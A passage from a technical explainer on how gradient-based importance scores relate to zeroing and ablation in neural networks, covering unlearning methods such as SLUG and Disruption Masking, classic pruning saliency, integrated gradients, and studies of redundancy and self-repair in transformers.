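| One layer, chosen by alignment only | 31.08% | 54.16% |
| One layer, chosen at random | 33.38% | 52.90% |
| One layer, chosen by importance only | 21.04% | 42.00% |

Every method in the table, including the one that edited a random layer, reduced the model's accuracy on the target person from 73.05% to 0%. The search keeps enlarging the step until recognition fails, so this drop doesn't show which layer matters, and the methods differ only in their side effects.

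The layer with the highest importance, a measure based on the gradient on the target data, did more damage on both collections than the random layer, although Cai and colleagues describe the random layer as the worst choice overall. This may be because dividing by ‖w‖ favours layers with small weights, which a given step changes by a large fraction.

SLUG's advantage over changing every layer also appears only on images of other celebrities, the images most like the target. On ImageNet, the two methods score almost the same. Part of the advantage on celebrities may come from trying several layers and keeping the best result. A stricter control would try the same number of random layers and keep the best of those.

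The method also works on Stable Diffusion, an image generator that uses a CLIP model to read its prompts. After the researchers edited one layer to remove Elon Musk, prompts with his name consistently produced pictures of electronic circuits, so the step had apparently connected the name to something else. Cai and colleagues say they can't claim that their edits completely erase a person from the model, and that hostile prompts might recover information that seems to be gone.

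### Disruption Masking

SLUG uses its alignment score to accept or reject a whole layer. Disruption Masking, which Sondej and colleagues introduced as part of MUDMAN, applies a similar test to each weight, changing it only if the unlearning gradient and the gradient on the other data have the same sign.

The unlearning gradient here is the gradient of a loss that falls as the model gets worse at the target. If that loss is the negated target loss, the unlearning gradient is −g. A weight then passes if g and h, the gradient on the other data, have opposite signs, because changing the weight to raise the target loss also lowers the other loss.

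Take a component with four weights and a step size of 0.01:

| Weight | g (target loss) | h (other loss) | −g | Same sign as h? | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 4 | 2 | −4 | No | 0 |
| w₂ | −3 | 1 | 3 | Yes | −0.03 |
| w₃ | 2 | −1 | −2 | Yes | +0.02 |
| w₄ | −1 | −3 | 1 | No | 0 |

Without the mask, all four weights would move. In a linear approximation based on the gradients, the target loss would rise by 0.30 and the other loss by 0.06. With the mask, the target loss rises by 0.13 and the other loss falls by 0.05.

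The mask blocked w₁ because the loss on the other data also depends on it, even though w₁ affects the target loss more than any other weight in the component. A masked step therefore measures how far the target loss can rise through changes that don't hurt the other data, while an ordinary gradient step measures how sensitive the target loss is to the component. A component that the model uses heavily for Paris and for everything else could score near zero on the masked test, so a low score isn't evidence that the model doesn't use it for Paris.

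A small side effect is also weaker evidence after masking, because the experimenter used the other data to choose which weights to change, so she should measure the side effect on fresh examples. The signs agree for about half the weights, as they would by chance, so a random mask that keeps the same number of weights is a useful control.

Masking guarantees a non-disruptive update only for small steps and for data like those used to compute h, although Sondej and colleagues write that it "ensures all updates are non-disruptive". Masking also requires a meaningful h. In the small layer, the loss on the other example is already at its minimum, so h is zero, the signs don't match and the mask blocks the step entirely. In a well-trained model, h computed from one batch of text may be mostly noise, so Sondej and colleagues use a running average over many batches. In their experiments, the mask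 accounted for most of MUDMAN's advantage over an earlier method.

Sondej and Yang, two of the same researchers, later found a weakness in masking individual weights. They computed the update for unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" and used the fact about Rome and Italy to decide which parts of it to block. They then checked how much the rest of the update would affect a paraphrase about Paris, which they wanted to change, and the fact about Madrid and Spain, which they wanted to preserve. The harmful entries for Madrid were in mostly the same rows and columns of the weight matrix as those for Rome, but not in exactly the same positions, so a mask on individual weights missed many of them.

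The stripes arise because the gradient of a weight matrix comes from multiplying incoming activations by gradients at the layer's output, so a single activation shared by many facts affects a whole row or column. When Sondej and Yang blocked entire rows and columns, the unwanted effect on Madrid fell from 33% to 5% of the wanted effect on Paris. The test covered only one matrix and a handful of capitals, but it suggests that individual weights are often the wrong unit for separating two concepts.

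*RepSelect* weakens whole directions of the update instead of blocking rows and columns. Its best version shrinks each direction according to how strongly the other data vary along it. Sondej and colleagues show that this is approximately the update that raises the target loss most for a given effect on the other data, whereas the plain gradient raises it fastest for a given distance moved. In their experiments, an unmodified gradient step failed to unlearn within the limit on side effects.

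### One small step and an optimised edit

SLUG takes a single step, but the step isn't small, because the search makes it as large as the task requires. A gradient reliably predicts the effect of a step only while the loss is roughly linear along it, which an experimenter can check by halving the step and seeing whether the effect halves. In the small layer, the gradient predicts that the target loss will rise by 0.2 at η = 0.05, and it rises by 0.21. At η = 0.1 the prediction is 0.4 and the rise is 0.44. At η = 1 the prediction is 4 and the rise is 8, so a step of that size no longer tests the slope at the original weights.

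An optimised edit also recomputes the gradient after every step, so later steps respond to the changes made by earlier ones. Suppose the earlier neuron, with an activation of 1, now has both of its outgoing weights set to 0, and the rest of the network supplies the logits of 2 for "Paris" and 0 for "Rome". The neuron contributes nothing to the answer, so zeroing it would have no effect.

One gradient step on the neuron with η = 1 gives it small outgoing weights, negative to "Paris" and positive to "Rome", and lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.88 to 0.85. Its incoming weight hasn't changed yet, because the neuron had no influence on the answer when the experimenter computed the gradient. The neuron now has some influence, so the next step also raises its incoming weight, which strengthens the neuron's effect and makes the gradient larger again. After five steps the probability of "Paris"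 is below 0.01.

The five-step edit succeeded by building an opposing signal in a neuron that originally had nothing to do with Paris. Even the single step had a small effect, although the model wasn't using the neuron for the answer. Edits at randomly chosen locations in real models can succeed too.

The gradient also changes over the course of a real edit. Sondej and colleagues tried a version of MUDMAN that computed the unlearning gradient once, on the original model, and kept reusing it. This initially worked about as well as the full method, which keeps recomputing the gradient, but later fell behind, apparently because the original gradient was out of date.

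Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, found something similar in Stable Diffusion. SalUn, an existing method, selects the weights with large gradients for a concept at the start, then trains only those. Mansi and colleagues recomputed the selection during training and found that it changed after every step. Updating it each time did less damage to related concepts and cut the number of steps from 1,300 to 900, though the run took six hours instead of two. A list of important weights based on one gradient describes the original model, and may not describe the model well halfway through an edit.

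Taking more steps doesn't always achieve more. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, repeated gradient ascent had no advantage over SLUG's single direction, and it needed careful stopping to avoid wrecking the model. In *RepSelect*, one update built from a single pass over the target data did as well as several passes. Longer runs made the model forget more at first, but retraining on related material undid more of the forgetting. One large step can thus remove a behaviour as well as many steps, but equal success at unlearning doesn't make the methods' results interchangeable as evidence about a component.

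The effect of a small gradient step may not predict the effect of a larger edit. A small step may barely change the answer even when a long edit to the same component could change it completely, as with the idle neuron. A small step may also look highly selective when a larger one would not be, as in the small layer. To find out whether an edit would be selective, an experimenter has to make it at the intended size and measure its effects.

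## How the two interventions are related mathematically

If we hold every weight in a network fixed except one, we can plot the target loss as a curve against that weight. Both interventions move along this curve from the same starting point. A gradient step moves the weight a short way in the direction that increases the loss, while zeroing moves it to w = 0, whatever the distance or direction. How well the two tests agree therefore depends on the shape of the curve.

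A Taylor expansion approximates this shape near the starting point. For a change δ in the weight,

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + gδ + ½hδ²

The slope g is the gradient for this one weight. The curvature h is the rate at which the slope changes as the weight increases. The full expansion also has terms in δ³ and higher powers of δ, which are tiny for small changes to the weight but may not be for large ones.

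Zeroing means δ = −w, and a gradient step means δ = ηg. Substituting these gives:

effect of zeroing ≈ −wg + ½w²h

effect of a gradient step ≈ ηg² + ½η²g²h

If η is small enough, only the ηg² term matters. For zeroing, keeping only the −wg term gives a first-order estimate, which would be exact if the loss were linear in w.

In the small layer with w₁ = 2 and a right answer of 3, the slope of the target loss is −2 and the curvature is 2. The formulas give 4 + 4 = 8 for zeroing and 0.4 + 0.04 = 0.44 for a step with η = 0.1. Both match the effects calculated earlier, because this layer's squared error has no terms above second order. The first-order estimate for zeroing is 4, half the true effect.

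For a component with many weights, wg becomes a sum with one product for each weight. The curvature becomes a table called the Hessian, with an entry for every pair of weights.

### Why the two tests rank components differently

Suppose the right answer in the small layer is 1 instead of 3. The slope is now +2, so a gradient step with η = 0.1 moves w₁ away from zero but still raises the loss by 0.44. Zeroing w₁ changes the loss by −4 + 4 = 0, because the output goes from one too high to one too low. An experimenter who only zeroed the weight would conclude that it made no difference to the target, although the output depends on it entirely.

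The size of the weight also matters for zeroing but not for a gradient step. A weight of 0.01 gets a high score from a gradient step if the loss is steep there, but zeroing it barely changes the loss because it is already near zero. A weight of 5 at a sharp minimum of the loss has a gradient of zero, so a gradient step doesn't move it, but zeroing it raises the loss by 12.5 times the curvature. Both rankings are valid, because the loss's sensitivity to a small change in a weight is different from the effect of removing the weight.

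### Estimating removal without removing anything

Researchers used slopes to estimate the effect of removal long before they studied concepts in language models. They wanted to prune networks by deleting parts that contributed little. Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization* (1988), defined a neuron's relevance as the network's error without it minus the error with it. Measuring this directly took too long because each neuron needed a separate pass through the training data, so they imagined a gate α that multiplies the neuron's output. The gate is 1 in the normal network and 0 when the neuron is removed. They computed the slope of the error with respect to α at α = 1 and assumed that it stayed the same down to α = 0.

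Multiplying a neuron's output by α has the same effect as multiplying all its outgoing weights by α. Mozer and Smolensky's estimate is therefore −wg summed over those weights, which is the first-order estimate of the effect of zeroing them.

Mozer and Smolensky found a case where the slope was misleading. They trained a small network to switch on if inputs A and B were both on (the rule), or if all four of its inputs were off (the exception). One hidden neuron learned the rule and the other learned the exception. By their count, the rule neuron accounted for fifteen cases and the exception neuron for one, but the estimated relevance was 0.029 for the rule neuron and 0.033 for the exception neuron. The squared error flattens out as the output approaches the right answer, and the network had learned the exception last, so most of the remaining slope came from that single case. When they used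 the absolute error, which doesn't flatten out, the estimates were 1.49 for the rule neuron and 0.17 for the exception neuron.

The usual loss for language models has the same weakness. Its slope with respect to the logit of the right answer is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. If p is 0.995, the slope is only −0.005. A gradient score can therefore make a component look unimportant for a fact when the model gives the right answer a probability close to 1.

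Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), dropped the slope altogether. They assumed that training had brought the network to a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero, and kept the curvature term:

saliency = ½hw²

"Optimal Brain Damage" also assumes that the loss is nearly quadratic and that deleting several weights raises it by the sum of the increases from deleting each one alone. The paper tested this on a network that read handwritten digits from postal codes and had 2,578 adjustable weights. The predicted loss agreed well with the real one until about 800 weights, or 30%, had been deleted, after which the real loss rose faster. Deleting the weights with the lowest saliency (the predicted increase in loss) first did much less damage than deleting the smallest weights first, so size alone was a poor guide to importance.

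The third assumption, that the increases in loss from zeroing weights separately add up to the increase from zeroing them together, fails when weights have the same effect. Suppose the loss is ½(u + v − 2)² and both weights are 1, so the loss is 0. Zeroing either weight raises the loss by 0.5, but zeroing both raises it by 2, twice the sum of the separate increases. The extra 1 comes from the off-diagonal Hessian entry for the pair, which Le Cun and colleagues ignored. In *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, Hassibi and Stork found that off-diagonal entries were often as large as the diagonal ones in every problem they examined.

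Hassibi and Stork's own method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the whole Hessian. It deletes one weight, adjusts the others to compensate and scores the deleted weight by how much the loss still rises. In the example, deleting u doesn't raise the loss, because v can move to 2. They tried both methods on a nine-weight network that had to detect when exactly one of two inputs was on. Optimal Brain Surgeon chose the right weight every time, but in some runs Optimal Brain Damage deleted a weight the network needed, and retraining couldn't repair the damage.

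That makes it better for pruning, but an interpretability researcher usually wants to know whether the current model uses a weight, not whether a readjusted model could work without it. For a single weight with everything else fixed, ½hw² is the right second-order term. The Hessian entries for pairs of weights matter when the component contains several weights.

First-order estimates are still popular because they take little compute. In *AtP∗*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations to test in the language model Chinchilla 70B on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Testing them directly takes a separate run of the model for each activation. They study attribution patching, which multiplies the gradient by the planned change in each activation and scores every component with only two runs and one gradient computation. If the planned change is to set an activation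 to zero, this is the same as Mozer and Smolensky's estimate.

### Why a concept's loss can have a slope at a minimum

When a network's total training loss is at a minimum, its slope is zero for every weight. Ranking components by this slope would be pointless, since any differences would come from imperfect training or rounding. The slopes for individual examples can still be large, because they only have to add up to zero.

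Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, took advantage of this by multiplying each component's activation by its gradient, as in the first-order estimate, but taking the absolute value for each example before averaging. If the signed values are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, their absolute values average about 0.8σ. The score therefore reflects how much the slopes vary between examples.

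Molchanov and colleagues compared this score with the real effect of removal in VGG-16, an image network they had trained to recognise bird species. They removed each of its 4,224 feature maps (the outputs of individual filters across an image) one at a time. Within layers, the first-order score had an average rank correlation of 0.73 with the real effects, compared with 0.59 for Optimal Brain Damage. Across the whole network, its correlation was only 0.14 because each layer's scores were on a different scale. Rescaling the scores layer by layer raised it to 0.73.

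The slope didn't always do better than the curvature. In AlexNet, another image network, trained on the much larger ImageNet collection, Optimal Brain Damage reached 0.72 across the whole network, while the first-order score reached 0.55 even after rescaling.

Someone studying a concept can avoid the cancellation more directly by averaging the slopes over only the target data. Suppose a weight has slopes of −3 and −1 on two target examples and +5 and −1 on two other examples. The four slopes sum to zero, but they average −2 on the target examples and therefore +2 on the others.

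### Opposing gradients

Suppose the training data consist of the target data and the other data and nothing else. Let p be the target data's share of the training loss:

L = pL_T + (1 − p)L_O

At an exact minimum of L, the gradients of the two parts cancel:

pg_T + (1 − p)g_O = 0, so g_O = −[p / (1 − p)] g_T

The gradient on the other data points in exactly the opposite direction from the gradient on the target data. For a small step, the first-order change in the other loss is η times the dot product of the two gradients, the quantity that *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) uses to analyse conflicts between forgetting and retention. Substituting for g_O gives:

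first-order change in other loss = ηg_T · g_O = −η[p / (1 − p)]‖g_T‖²

This is negative unless g_T is zero. A tiny step that makes the model worse at the target therefore makes it better, on average, at everything else it trained on. The equation holds separately for every weight, so the result applies to any component, including those unrelated to the concept.

We can think of training as a compromise between two losses. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) models them as parabolas along a line, with their lowest points in different places. A model that minimises the combined loss sits somewhere between those points. A step away from the target loss's lowest point is therefore a step towards the other loss's lowest point, so the other loss falls at first and rises only if the step goes past that point.

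For a single weight, adding the curvature term shows when the benefit runs out:

change in other loss ≈ −η[p / (1 − p)]g_T² + ½η²g_T²h_O

The side effect becomes harmful when η exceeds 2p / [(1 − p)h_O]. The range of beneficial η may be fairly wide if the target data make up half the training loss, but it is tiny if they make up a millionth, as a single fact might. In that case, the experimenter will probably see only the harm from the curvature term.

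The average loss on the other data can also improve while the loss on some of that data gets worse. In the four-slope case, the step lowers the weight, which reduces the loss on the example in the other data with slope +5 but raises it on the one with slope −1. If the first example were about cooking and the second about Marseille, the model would get worse at Marseille even though the average improved. The opposing-gradients result therefore does not rule out side effects on a closely related subject.

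The derivation also has assumptions that real models meet only roughly:

- The model is at an exact minimum of the combined loss. Developers usually stop training a language model well before that, and often train it further on different material.
- The two datasets together make up all the training data, in the right proportions. Experimenters normally use small samples, and their paraphrases may never have appeared in training.
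- Training minimised these losses and nothing else. Many training procedures also penalise large weights, which leaves a gradient that the two data losses don't cancel.
- The step is small enough for the slope to determine the result.

If a model could still improve at predicting text in general, the gradients on two kinds of text may point the same way. In that case, a step that raises the loss on one also raises the loss on the other. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) handles this by removing the part of the forgetting step that lies along the gradient on the other data. This eliminates the side effect only to first order, since curvature can still raise the other loss.

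*Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) similarly analyzes single directions in a weight matrix. Where forgetting and retention strongly conflict along a direction, a small update that helps one must harm the other. At an exact minimum of the combined loss, no direction would have this first-order conflict.

At an exact minimum, SLUG's alignment score would also be −1 for every layer with a non-zero gradient, so it couldn't distinguish between them. Disruption Masking would let through every weight with a non-zero gradient, whereas in practice only about half pass. Some real gradients do oppose each other strongly. In a study of memorisation, Maini and colleagues measured cosines below −0.75 between the gradients of clean and mislabelled examples. But *Loss is Not Behavior* (2026) also cites work that attributes failures of gradient ascent to statistical dependence between the target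 data and the other data, so an experimenter can't assume that the side effects will be harmless.

### Two weights that a small step can barely tell apart

Even when every assumption holds, a small step can be uninformative about selectivity. Consider a model with two weights, a = 2 and b = 0.5. The target data and the other data each make up half the training loss, and each weight adds its own part to both losses:

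| Weight | Target loss | Other loss |
|---|---|---|
| a = 2 | ½(a − 2.1)² | 2(a − 1.975)² |
| b = 0.5 | 2(b − 0.525)² | 0.1b² |

For both weights, the slope is −0.1 on the target loss and +0.1 on the other loss. The slopes cancel, so the model is at an exact minimum. A gradient step with η = 0.1 lowers each weight by 0.01.

| Intervention | Target effect | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Step on a | +0.00105 | −0.0008 |
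| Step on b | +0.0012 | −0.00099 |
| Zero a | +2.2 | +7.8 |
| Zero b | +0.55 | −0.025 |

A gradient step on either weight has nearly the same effects. Both weights look like good places to weaken the concept, since the loss on other data even falls slightly. Zeroing a, however, makes the model much worse at the target and even worse at everything else, while zeroing b makes it worse at the target and slightly better on other data. Only b is therefore selective for the target under zeroing.

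The difference comes from the curvature. For a, the curvature of the other loss is 4, so the curvature term adds ½ × 2² × 4 = 8 to the side effect of zeroing. For b, the curvature is 0.2, so the term adds 0.025. The small differences between the two gradient steps also come from the curvature, but an experimenter measuring a real model with a limited sample of text probably could not distinguish them from noise.

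A first-order estimate of zeroing wouldn't help her. For the side effect of zeroing a, it gives −wg = −0.2, a slight improvement, but the true effect is +7.8. For b it gives −0.05, which has the right sign.

A larger gradient step would distinguish the weights. With η = 1, the side effect is +0.01 for a and −0.009 for b. In this example the gradient step happens to move both weights towards zero, reaching it at η = 20 for a and η = 5 for b. In a real network, a long step on a component with many weights usually wouldn't set them all to zero.

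Zeroing gets the right answer here because the example has no redundancy, and zero isn't an abnormal state for it.

### Saturation

The quadratic formula explains the two-weight example completely because the losses are parabolas. Neural networks also contain functions that are steep in some places and almost flat in others. One is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1:

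σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

At x = 10 the output is 0.99995 and the slope is about 0.000045. The function is saturated there, so changing the input slightly has almost no effect. If the input came from a weight of 10 multiplied by an activation of 1, a small step on the weight would barely change the output, but zeroing the weight would set the input to zero and lower the output to 0.5.

The first-order estimate of the fall is 10 × 0.000045 = 0.00045, which is more than a thousand times too small. Adding the curvature term raises the estimate only to about 0.0027, because the curve is nearly straight as well as nearly flat at x = 10. A two-term Taylor expansion can't capture a steep region that far from the starting point.

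Saturation may explain a discrepancy in one of Mozer and Smolensky's tests. They trained a network in which only one of four inputs was necessary. The estimated relevance of that input was 0.46, while removing it raised the error by 5.36. The estimate still identified the right input, which was enough for pruning, but it was a poor measure of how much the network depended on that input.

Transformers have saturated functions too. An attention head converts its scores into attention weights with a softmax, a version of the sigmoid for several options. If one token has nearly all the attention, a small change to a query or key barely affects the weights, but replacing the query or key entirely may shift attention to other tokens. Kramár and colleagues therefore recompute the softmax with the new query or key and apply the linear estimate only to the rest of the network. Saturated attention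 is one of the main reasons gradient scores and direct interventions disagree in real transformers.

Cancellation can have the same result. Suppose replacing a component raises the loss by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.95 through later layers, for a total of +0.05. If the linear estimate overestimates the size of the second effect by 5%, it gives −0.9975 for that effect and 0.0025 for the total, which makes the component look twenty times less important than it is. To find such cases, Kramár and colleagues repeatedly recompute the scores, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time so that the two effects no longer cancel.

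These are examples of what Li and Janson mean when they call gradient measures of importance "inherently *local*". They add that averaging over many inputs doesn't remove the problem. If a component is saturated on every target example, its average slope is still close to zero.

### Moving gradually from the original weight to zero

Between a tiny step and complete removal, an experimenter can multiply the component's weights by a factor α and lower it from 1 to 0. In the two-weight example, she would see the side effects separate early:

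| α | Target effect, a | Side effect, a | Target effect, b | Side effect, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.04 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.005 |
| 0.5 | +0.6 | +1.9 | +0.15 | −0.019 |
| 0 | +2.2 | +7.8 | +0.55 | −0.025 |

Reducing a by 10% is enough to show that it isn't selective. The earlier gradient step lowered a by only 0.5%, which was too little to show this. Reducing a gradually also shows whether most of the damage happens near the original weights or close to zero, where the network may be in a state that never occurred in training.

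The slopes along this path add up to the effect of zeroing. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this idea in a method called integrated gradients. They developed it to measure how much each input feature, such as a pixel, contributes to a prediction, but the calculation also works for weights:

effect of zeroing = −w × (average slope between 0 and w)

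This is the first-order estimate with the slope at the original weight replaced by the average slope along the path. For a in the example, the slope of the other loss is +0.1 at a = 2 and −7.9 at a = 0. The average is −3.9, so the effect is −2 × −3.9 = 7.8, which is exactly the result of zeroing. The first-order estimate had the wrong sign because the slope is positive at a = 2 but turns negative just below it.

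Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the problem with flat regions using a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the plain gradient attributes none of the output to x. The average slope from 0 to 2 is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) points out that the plain gradient uses only the original input's end of the path, where saturation causes problems. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) use gradient scores to split a network's weights into separate mechanisms, and suggest integrated gradients as a possible remedy for the scores' unreliability.

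Integrated gradients have no advantage over zeroing for measuring the total effect of a single component. Zeroing takes one run of the model, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues typically evaluate the network between 20 and 300 times along the path. Integrated gradients are useful for dividing the total effect among many parts. If the experimenter scales all of a layer's weights down to zero together, she can record each weight's contribution, and the contributions add up to the effect of zeroing the layer. A weight's contribution may differ from the effect of zeroing it alone, because the other weights are shrinking at the same time.

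How the credit is divided also depends on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs, as the inputs rise from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Along a straight line, the first input is always the smaller one and gets all the credit for the output of 1. If we instead change the inputs one after the other and average over both orders, each gets half. They call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. They also argued that the straight line was the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they justify the method from different sets of assumptions.

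The experimenter also has to choose where the path ends. If she moves a component's output gradually towards its average instead of towards zero, the slopes add up to the effect of mean ablation. Integrated gradients account for changes in the slope along the path, but not for a badly chosen replacement.

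## Where gradient scores and zeroing disagree about importance

The formulas show that gradient scores and zeroing can rank components differently, but not how often this happens in trained networks. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) compared the two rankings in transformers small enough to test every component.

### Ye's comparison

Each model had 20 components: four attention heads and one MLP block in each of four layers. Ye trained some models to reverse a list of numbers and others to sort one. The training lists had three to seven numbers, and the test lists had eight to eleven. An answer counted as correct only if the whole list was right.

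The gradient score was the length of the gradient for a component's weights, averaged over 50 batches and adjusted for the number of weights. For attention heads, Ye used only the weights that determine what a head writes, not the query and key weights. The ablation score was the fall in accuracy after replacing the component's output with its mean or with zero.

| Task | Models | Rank correlation with mean ablation | Rank correlation with zeroing |
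|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 9 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Sorting | 10 | 0.27 | 0.34 |

Zeroing and mean ablation give similar results, so the choice between them doesn't explain the low correlation on sorting. The ten sorting models differed only in their random seeds, but their correlations under mean ablation ranged from −0.18 to 0.64.

Ye calls a component a Gradient Bloat if the gradient ranks it at least six places higher than ablation does, and a Hidden Hero if the gradient ranks it at least six places lower. In the sorting models, 21 of the 35 Bloat heads were in the second layer and none were in the last, while 17 of the 31 Hero heads were in the last layer. Gradients were about three times as long in the second layer as in the last.

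Part of the disagreement may therefore come from differences in the scale of the scores between layers. Molchanov and colleagues had the same problem with their image network until they rescaled the scores layer by layer. Ye doesn't report rescaled scores.

### What gradient length leaves out

Ye's score roughly measures how much a gradient step of fixed length would raise the loss. It does not estimate the effect of zeroing, because the first-order estimate of that effect multiplies the gradient by the weights, and Ye's score leaves out the weights.

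Even that is only approximate, because Ye measures the gradient's length on each batch and then averages the lengths. If the gradients on two batches are equal and opposite, a step based on both doesn't move the weights, but the average length is still large.

The two rankings also measure effects on different outcomes. The gradient is of the loss, while the ablation score uses whole-list accuracy, which stays the same when a change is too small to alter an answer. Ye's results are good evidence that gradient length poorly predicts which components a sorting model needs, but they don't show whether the first-order estimate would have done better.

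Noise in the ablation scores could also lower the correlation. When Huang ranked all 144 heads of GPT-2 small by zeroing, the rankings from two separate halves of the data had a correlation of 0.974, so the ranking was stable enough to compare with another method's. Ye reports no such check. The accuracies for the intact sorting models are all whole percentages, which is consistent with a test of 100 lists per model. If so, a fall of three percentage points represents a difference of three lists.

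### The fourteenfold claim

Ye attributes the Bloats to redundancy. Removing them from the sorting models one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing a model's Bloats together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage expected from the individual removals.

But 3.1 points is the average drop for one component, and the joint removal took out several, so its effect should be compared with the sum of the individual drops. Ye doesn't say how many components the joint removals included, but 35 Bloat heads across ten models is 3.5 per model. Adding the individual drops would predict a total of 3.5 × 3.1, or about 11 points, and the actual drop was about four times as large. The ratio would be lower if the removals also included MLP blocks, which the count of 35 omits.

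Another of Ye's experiments had a similar result. Removing only the top two Bloats from each sorting model lowered accuracy by 25.4 points, again about four times the drop expected from two typical Bloats combined (6.2 points). However, the top two may have had larger individual effects than the rest.

Individual models also vary widely around the average. In one model, removing a single Bloat lowered accuracy by 9 points on average, and removing all of them together lowered it by 14, less than twice that. In two others, removing them together reduced accuracy to zero.

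A fourfold excess is still a large effect, and it changes the interpretation of the sorting result. Removing the top two Heroes from a sorting model lowered its score by 13.9 points, while removing the top two Bloats lowered it by 25.4. If we judge components in pairs, the gradient ranking was correct for sorting and the single-ablation ranking was not, though the results varied widely between models. On reversal, removing the Heroes had the larger effect, at 36.4 points against 10.1 for the Bloats.

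Ye does not control for how much damage removing any group of that size would do. Removing three or four of 20 components is drastic, and most of the Bloats are in the first two layers, which everything later depends on. Comparing them with random groups from the same layers, as Huang does, would have addressed this.

### Redundancy without repair

Ye writes that the Bloats compensate for one another, but a joint effect can be larger than the sum of its parts without any compensation. Suppose a model answers correctly whenever its margin, the logit for the right answer minus the logit for the wrong one, is positive. Two heads each add 2 to the margin, and the rest of the network subtracts 1. Zeroing either head leaves a margin of 1, so the answer is still correct, but zeroing both leaves a margin of −1, so the answer is wrong.

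| Heads removed | Margin | Answer | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Right | 0 |
| Either one | 1 | Right | 0.26 |
| Both | −1 | Wrong | 1.26 |

Removing either head leaves accuracy unchanged, but removing both destroys it. The loss follows a similar but less stark pattern, with the joint rise more than twice the sum of the separate rises. Yet each head does exactly the same thing whether or not the other is present, and accuracy holds when one is removed because the model's margin on the correct answer was large enough.

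The first-order estimate is much too low here because the loss is nearly flat at a margin of 3. The estimate is 0.09 for removing one head, about a third of the true effect, and 0.19 for removing both, less than a sixth. Redundancy can therefore make a gradient score too low as well as too high.

### Self-repair

In self-repair, by contrast, other components change what they do after an ablation. McGrath and colleagues (2023) named this the Hydra effect. When they ablated an attention layer in a language model, later layers made up for some of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024) found self-repair after ablating single attention heads on ordinary text. The repair was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts.

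Now suppose head A adds 2 to the margin and head B adds nothing while A is active. If we zero A, B adds 2 instead. The rest of the network still subtracts 1.

| Heads removed | Margin |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| A | 1 |
| B | 1 |
| A and B | −1 |

The intact model uses head A for its answer. It doesn't use head B, but B is still connected with the task. An experimenter who zeroes one head at a time would wrongly conclude that neither is connected with the task, because zeroing either head alone doesn't change any score.

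A gradient score may do better than zeroing on A. If B switches on only after A's output has dropped a long way, a slight reduction in A lowers the margin by the full amount, so A's gradient is nonzero. If B makes up for every small loss as it happens, A's gradient is zero too. In either case, B's own gradient is zero while B is inactive.

To find backups like B, the experimenter has to remove A first. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) turns this into a score. For a component u and a set S of components that the experimenter has already identified:

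backup score = size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect in the intact model

The effect of u is the change in the logits when we ablate it. If we measure effects by the margin, B's effect grows from 0 to 2 once A is gone, so its score is 2. An irrelevant component scores 0 because its effect is small with or without A. The two heads that each added 2 regardless of the other also score 0. Accuracy couldn't distinguish those heads from a real backup, since removing the second one changes the answer in both examples.

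### Patching and ablation can disagree without any repair

Researchers often check gradient scores against activation patching, which replaces a component's output on one input with its output on another, without changing the weights. Self-repair is an obvious explanation when patching makes a component look important and ablation doesn't, but it is not the only one. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves that the two methods can disagree even if every other component stays exactly as it was.

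The theory covers a model that chooses between two answers according to whether a score is positive or negative. Each component adds its own amount to the score. Call that amount c(A) on input A and c(B) on input B. For an experimenter who intervenes while the model processes B:

change from patching = c(A) − c(B)

change from ablation = −c(B)

Patching depends on how a component's contribution differs between the two inputs, while ablation depends only on its contribution to B. Neither quantity limits the other. In Khemais's construction, each of two components contributes +1 on A and −½ on B, so the model's score is +2 on A and −1 on B. Patching one component raises the score on B from −1 to +½, which flips the answer. Ablating it raises the score only to −½, which doesn't. The same holds for the other component, so patching identifies two components that can each flip the answer, while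 ablation identifies none that are necessary for it.

In a model this simple, multiplying the slope by the planned change gives the exact effect of either patching or ablation. A gradient score that estimates patching will still disagree with ablation, because the two interventions make different changes. An experimenter should check that both scores refer to the same change before attributing a disagreement to the linear approximation.

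Khemais also trained small transformers on a lookup task. The model reads a list of keys with their values, then a marker and one more token. The plain marker means the token is the key to look up, while the coded marker means the token stands for the key and the model has to decode it first.

In one network, patching the output of the first MLP block changed the answer in 85% of cases. Khemais then edited the weights to delete the directions along which that output differed between plain and coded inputs. The network still answered 57% of the coded inputs correctly. On nearly all the others, it answered as if the coded token were a plain one, so the edit had disabled the decoding but left the lookup intact.

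Khemais reads this as a component that suffices under patching but is far from necessary under ablation. "Far from necessary" is too strong, since 43% of the answers were wrong, and the experiment can't rule out that self-repair preserved some of the correct ones. The proof shows that such a gap can occur without self-repair, but not that self-repair was absent from this network.

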